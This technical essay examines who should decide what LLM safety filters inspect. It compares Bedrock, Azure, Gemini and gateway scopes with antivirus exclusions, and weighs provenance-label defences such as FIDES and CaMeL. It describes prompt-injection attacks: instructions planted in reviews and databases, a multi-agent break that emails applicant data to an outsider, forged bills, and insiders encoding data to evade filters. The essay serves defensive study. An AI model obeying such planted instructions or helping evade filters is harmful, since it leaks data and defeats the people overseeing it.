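The three kinds of scanner also leave different evidence of what they skipped. Bedrock's trace shows the number of characters checked and the total, while AWS WAF's log identifies an oversized part but doesn't show how much of it went unread. Antivirus software produces no alert for an excluded file, just as it produces none for a clean one. Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location* notes that files excluded from Defender's antivirus can still set off alerts in its separate system for detecting suspicious behaviour.

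Microsoft tested whether its reason for the four exclusions was still valid, and Cloudflare reconsidered its limit when a new flaw appeared. Both reviews followed a change in the threat. The companies chose to publish these cases, so we can't infer from them how many other exclusions no longer serve their purpose.

### Files have interpreters, and prompts do not

Skipping a file in an antivirus scan differs from skipping part of a conversation in what the unscanned material can do. Exchange opens a mail database as a store of messages, so it won't carry out an instruction such as "Export every mailbox" in an email. The antivirus can skip the database file at fairly low risk because its contents normally become dangerous only if another program runs them.

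Software flaws can break this separation, as the React flaw did, but developers can repair them. A website can also remove the cause of SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. SQL injection then fails even in parts of the request that the firewall didn't read.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models process only a sequence of tokens and enforce no boundary between instructions and data. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. The cleaning company can call its help pages "reference material", but the label doesn't limit what the model does with them.

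This makes unscanned text riskier for a language model than for a well-built website. It also makes scanning a less reliable defence, because an attacker can rephrase a planted instruction in endless ways. David C therefore warns against depending on filters that block known bad phrases, and puts more weight on fixed limits on what the system can do. For example, a model reading email from strangers shouldn't have access to tools those strangers would not be allowed to use.

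## Who should control the scope

Fixed limits on an assistant's tools reduce the harm that unchecked text can do, but someone still has to decide what the filter reads. Bedrock leaves much of that decision to callers, who can choose which passages to have checked. By contrast, Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes core protections in its Gemini models that apply to every prompt and response and that customers cannot change. The table compares these two approaches with the other main cases.

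| Case | Who sets the scope | What the filter reads by default | Who can overrule this | Report of unread text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Converse | Caller | All ordinary message text, but not the system prompt | An administrator, by adding a compulsory guardrail | Character count in the trace |
| Bedrock, InvokeModel | Caller | The whole prompt, except that the prompt-attack filter reads nothing | An administrator, in the same way | Character count in the trace |
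| Bedrock, compulsory guardrail | Administrator | System prompt and messages; tool results uncertain | Callers, but only in selective mode | Character count in the trace |
| Azure OpenAI, documents | Caller | Latest user message, with no document check | A caller can name another guardrail; an administrator can require a minimum | No count in Microsoft's sample response |
| Foundry agents | Whoever assigns the guardrail | Whatever the model's guardrail covers | Anyone who gives the agent its own guardrail | No count described |
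| LiteLLM | Gateway's code and administrator | The text that the code extracts | Administrator, through skip settings | None for the tool results it missed |
| Gemini core protections | Provider | All prompts and responses | No customer | None described |
| Antivirus on Exchange | Administrator, on Microsoft's advice | Everything not on the exclusion list | Administrator | None |
| AWS WAF | Amazon sets a maximum; administrator chooses within it | First 8 or 16 KB of the body | Administrator, by blocking large requests | Log names the oversized part, not the amount unread |

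Of these, only Bedrock counts the characters its filter did not inspect. It returns the count to the caller, who is also the person most likely to have excluded that text from inspection.

### The case for the caller

The caller knows where each passage came from, but a filter may not be able to tell once the application has joined the passages into one prompt. The cleaning company's developer also knows that staff wrote the help pages and that the pages passed a nightly check. Anyone choosing what to inspect without that knowledge would have to inspect too much or guess.

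Privacy is another reason to let the caller control the scope. Suppose a hospital pays an outside company to check staff questions for abuse. If the same request contains a ward list, sending it would give that company patients' names it doesn't need for the check. Microsoft acknowledges a related concern about its own abuse monitoring, which can involve storing prompts and having people read them. Some customers with highly sensitive data don't want this or have no right to permit it, so Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for different terms.

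How much privacy a narrow scope gives depends on who runs the filter. If one company runs both the filter and the model, it still receives the ward list, and excluding the list from inspection only keeps it out of the filter's findings. The hospital would protect patients better by removing their names before sending the request, or by running the filter on its own machines.

The caller's knowledge of a text is a better reason to let callers describe it than to let them exempt it from inspection. If a caller identifies a passage as a web page, the filter can choose the right check for it. Skipping the page helps only if the page is safe, which the developer may never have verified.

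### The case for the administrator

A developer who narrows the scope gets lower bills, faster answers and fewer complaints about blocked messages. But if an injection then leaks customer records, the customers and the rest of the organisation bear most of the loss. These incentives affect even honest developers. Someone under pressure to fix a slow assistant will find good reasons to believe that the help pages are safe.

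An administrator can also set one rule for applications that no one person understands. AWS presents central enforcement partly as a way to reduce work, because a security team no longer has to check each account's configuration.

But administrators have budgets too, and a compulsory filter can be the largest item in the filtering bill. They also know less about each application than the caller does. Central control doesn't keep a scope up to date either, as the Exchange exclusions showed. And in a company with one developer, the administrator and the caller are the same person, so giving the decision to the administrator doesn't change who makes it.

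I would still give the administrator the final say in a large organisation, mainly because reviewers would then have one setting to check instead of dozens of code paths.

### The case for the provider

Some harms fall mostly on people outside the organisation, as when a company's assistant helps someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. The assistant's developer and administrator then have too little reason to pay for enough checking, so the provider has a case for keeping some filters on even if its customers would prefer them off. Providers already do this, though their terms differ.

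| Provider | Safeguards a customer cannot simply switch off | Terms for an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Protections against severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons | None described |
| Microsoft | Filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence | Approval, open only to some customers |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity safeguards | Verified identity, an approved tier, and limits on use |
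| OpenAI | Cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Approval for particular work; other safeguards stay on |

Google lets any developer turn off its adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Microsoft considers requests to modify its filters only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, so a small company with a good reason to change them may have no way to ask.

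Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, gives the most detailed terms. It has three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and may need to show photo identification. Organisations that test systems by attacking them can apply for the second, which allows up to 75 users. The third covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every third-tier application with the US government. All three tiers ban extortion and denial-of-service attacks, among other uses.

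Approval covers an organisation's internal work, and the organisation must apply separately to serve customers. Under a similar OpenAI limit, approved users in managed workspaces cannot extend their access to customers or third parties. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* collects details of each applicant's organisation and intended uses.

These exemptions depend on who the customer is and what work they do, and they don't let a caller hide one paragraph from a filter. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain data to watch for misuse, although organisations that already have certain retention exemptions can avoid this for internal work. A customer may therefore have to give up some privacy to get a more lenient filter.

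Provider control also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Customers also may not know that a safeguard has acted. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was making one safeguard visible after criticism that it silently downgraded requests. The safeguard applies to using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier AI. Users would be able to see when a flagged request went to an older model, and the API would return a reason for a refusal.

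A provider's filters also can't account for each customer's rules. A general safeguard against weapons wouldn't stop the cleaning company's assistant from granting an undeserved refund. The case for provider control is strong for a short list of severe harms, but it doesn't extend to every document a company retrieves.

### Labels that follow the text

A caller's mark is a claim the caller makes about text when sending a request. *Provenance* is a record of where the text came from, which software can attach when the text arrives and carry through later steps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues for controls based on source because attackers respond to each content detector by finding a new way around it.

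Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), shows how this can work. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. System and user messages start as trusted. Code around each tool labels the results, either as a whole or field by field, so an email's date can be labeled trusted and its body untrusted.

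When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets a label that keeps the restrictions of both, so combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Language models make this harder because no one can reliably tell which words in a prompt influenced the answer. FIDES cautiously assumes that all of them did, so one untrusted review in the travel assistant's conversation makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

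That would stop the assistant from booking anything once it had read a review. FIDES avoids this by storing the reviews in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A second model with no tools can read and summarise the reviews, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable labelled untrusted. The main model can then send the summary to the customer without reading it. It can also open the variable, but then loses access to actions that require a trusted context.

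Before each tool call, fixed code applies two main rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from trusted data.
- A message may contain only data that all its recipients are allowed to read.

A policy can require both rules or, for some messages, accept either. The check doesn't have to recognise an attack. For example, if a review tells the assistant to book a different hotel, the code can refuse the booking because of the review's label, even if the wording looks innocent.

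Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo's automatic scoring got wrong. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

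| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Average completion across the four areas fell from 84 per cent for the ordinary agent to 50 per cent for FIDES with checks. Completion had already fallen by about 24 points before any check ran, because the model handled hidden text poorly, and better models should recover some of that loss. The checks themselves lowered completion by about 11 points, and some of the tasks lost this way required following instructions in an untrusted file.

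### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, goes further by setting the plan first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values, such as an address, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. A policy written in ordinary code allows or denies each tool call before it runs.

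An instruction in a guest's review therefore can't add a step to the plan. It can still change a value the plan uses, such as the hotel's email address, so the interpreter also has to check the labels.

Three later reruns found CaMeL very secure but costly:

- On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that it completed 37.5 per cent with policies on, and 67 to 71 per cent with them off. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with policies on.
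- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded across the full benchmark, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59.
- *Kairos* (2026) reports near-zero attack success and completion of around 40 per cent.

Each team that reran CaMeL was presenting a rival system and may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as its own. Still, three teams got similar results.

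A low completion rate can also make these systems look worse than they are. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that many ordinary agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. They compared agents on the tasks each could finish without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent finished 24 per cent, FIDES 50 per cent, and Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, 59 per cent.

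Prudentia gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also prompt the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This saves time, but endorsing a malicious email also approves every instruction in it.

### Where provenance labels fail

Labels work only if every step preserves them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) broke a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated that text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole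 request as a trusted instruction and sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks after the change, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

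The same mistake can happen inside one program. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted values as trusted once a program inserted them into a string. The cleaning company's developer makes a similar error by putting a customer's delivery note into the system prompt.

A correct label also can't show whether untrusted data is true. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that control a computer through its screen. The adapted version kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance, but an advert disguised as a cookie notice could still get the agent to click on it, because the plan already included dismissing cookie notices.

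In Garby and colleagues' successor to CaMeL, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The genuine and forged bills would have carried the same label. A content filter might flag something odd in the forgery, so labels don't replace filters.

FIDES and CaMeL use labels to decide what an agent may do. I suggest that the same labels could also set a filter's scope. The application would send every untrusted passage to the injection check, along with any summary a model had written from one. A filter that relied on message roles might miss the summary because it would look like the model's own words.

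Someone would still have to label the sources correctly, but a developer would label the hotel search once, in code that a colleague can review, instead of deciding again for every request. The scheme would also need a separate rule for end users. FIDES and CaMeL assume that the user is trustworthy, so a filter that read only the text they define as untrusted would skip a user's abusive message.

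### A rule that lets callers add checks but not remove them

A middle rule would use the caller's knowledge without depending on it for safety. Callers could describe where a passage came from and ask for extra checks, but they couldn't remove a check that the administrator or provider required. For each passage:

checks that run = required checks + checks the caller adds

Bedrock already combines guardrails in roughly this way. Microsoft says that in Foundry, an agent's guardrail instead "fully overrides" the one on its model.

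Callers can get around the rule if a description can reduce the required checks. For example, a caller could avoid the injection check by labeling a web page "developer's instructions", without formally removing anything. I would therefore let descriptions add checks or improve how a check runs, but require evidence before a description removes one. The table shows how this could work if an administrator required checks for harmful content and injections everywhere.

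| Passage | What the caller may say | What still runs | What the caller may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "The developer wrote this" | Harmful-content check; injection check unless the text matches an approved copy | A check for personal data |
| Retrieved page | "This is a help page" | Both checks, with the injection check treating the text as a document | A check that the reply agrees with the page |
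| Tool result | "These are guests' reviews" | Both checks, even if the caller gives no description | A check for personal data |

The approved copy deals with the false alarms that developers' instructions cause. An administrator would review the fixed part of the system prompt and store a *fingerprint* of it, a short code, computed from the text, that changes if anyone edits a word. The gateway or provider would compare each request's fingerprint with the stored one. A customer's name inserted into the prompt would count as a separate passage and get the full check.

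The same method could reduce costs. If the cleaning company stored fingerprints of help pages that had passed its nightly check, the live filter could skip both those pages and the approved system prompt. It would read only the question and the earlier conversation, which make up 4,200 of the 14,700 characters. At Amazon's price for content filters, that would cost $750 per million requests instead of $2,250. The company would have to clear the fingerprints whenever the rules or the filter changed. It would also miss harm that appears only when the filter reads all the passages together.

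*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer might justify less restrictive labels. A signature shows who approved a page but not that it is harmless, because an employee can sign a page after pasting in a customer's comment.

Developers will sometimes need an exemption, and the administrator should be able to grant one with an expiry date. The rule protects less well against hostile callers than careless ones, because an insider could encode the hospital's ward list so that the filter doesn't recognise the names, then ask the model to decode it.

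### Coverage alarms, sampling and separate thresholds

An organisation that can't adopt the whole rule can still make gaps easier to find. The simplest step is to set an alarm on coverage, using Bedrock's count or one from the gateway. An alarm for sudden changes would work better than one for a fixed minimum, because an application that marks only the customer's question may normally have 1.4 per cent coverage. If coverage falls from 90 to 12 per cent after a software update, someone has probably added a mark that excludes everything else.

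A short attack can still go unnoticed if the only measure is the percentage of text inspected. It would be better to record how many uninspected characters came from each source, and to raise an alarm for any uninspected text that an outsider could have written. The gateway needs to know where text came from to do this, so provenance labels are useful even for a simple alarm.

Sampling can test whether callers' assumptions are right. Suppose the cleaning company marks only questions, but sends the unmarked text from a random 1 per cent of requests to the filter afterwards. For a million requests, this would mean 10,000 samples and cost about $22.50 for content filters. If a fraction *p* of requests contained an attack in the unmarked text, and the filter caught a fraction *d* of attacks, the chance of finding at least one in *n* samples would be:

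chance of finding an attack = 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

If one in every 1,000 requests were an attack and the filter caught half of the attacks, the company would almost certainly find at least one in a sample of about 10,000 requests. If only one in 10,000 were an attack, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. A filter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would also produce about 100 false alarms in the sample, and paying someone to read them could easily cost more than the filter.

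Sampling doesn't protect the customers whose requests contained the attacks, since the model has already answered, but the company can use the results to decide whether it needs a wider scope. Anthropic similarly uses some classifiers that act on dangerous requests in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline. A company that left text out for privacy reasons should run the sampled check on its own machines, since otherwise it would be sending out the text it wanted to keep private.

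Checking more of the conversation can be easier to tolerate when each source has its own threshold. The cleaning company might require strong evidence before blocking its own system prompt as a suspected injection, but much less before withholding a web page. Foundry already lets customers set different severity thresholds for violence and other harmful content at different points in an agent's work. Microsoft's guide confusingly calls "Low" the least restrictive level, although it flags content of low severity and above and so catches the most. An administrator should test the setting with a mild example before relying on it.

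A lenient threshold for one field also gives an attacker a reason to get text into that field. If the filter checks the system prompt leniently, it must not check the customer's delivery note leniently just because a template put the note there. The code that assigns the threshold therefore needs the source of each passage as well as the field the caller sent it in.
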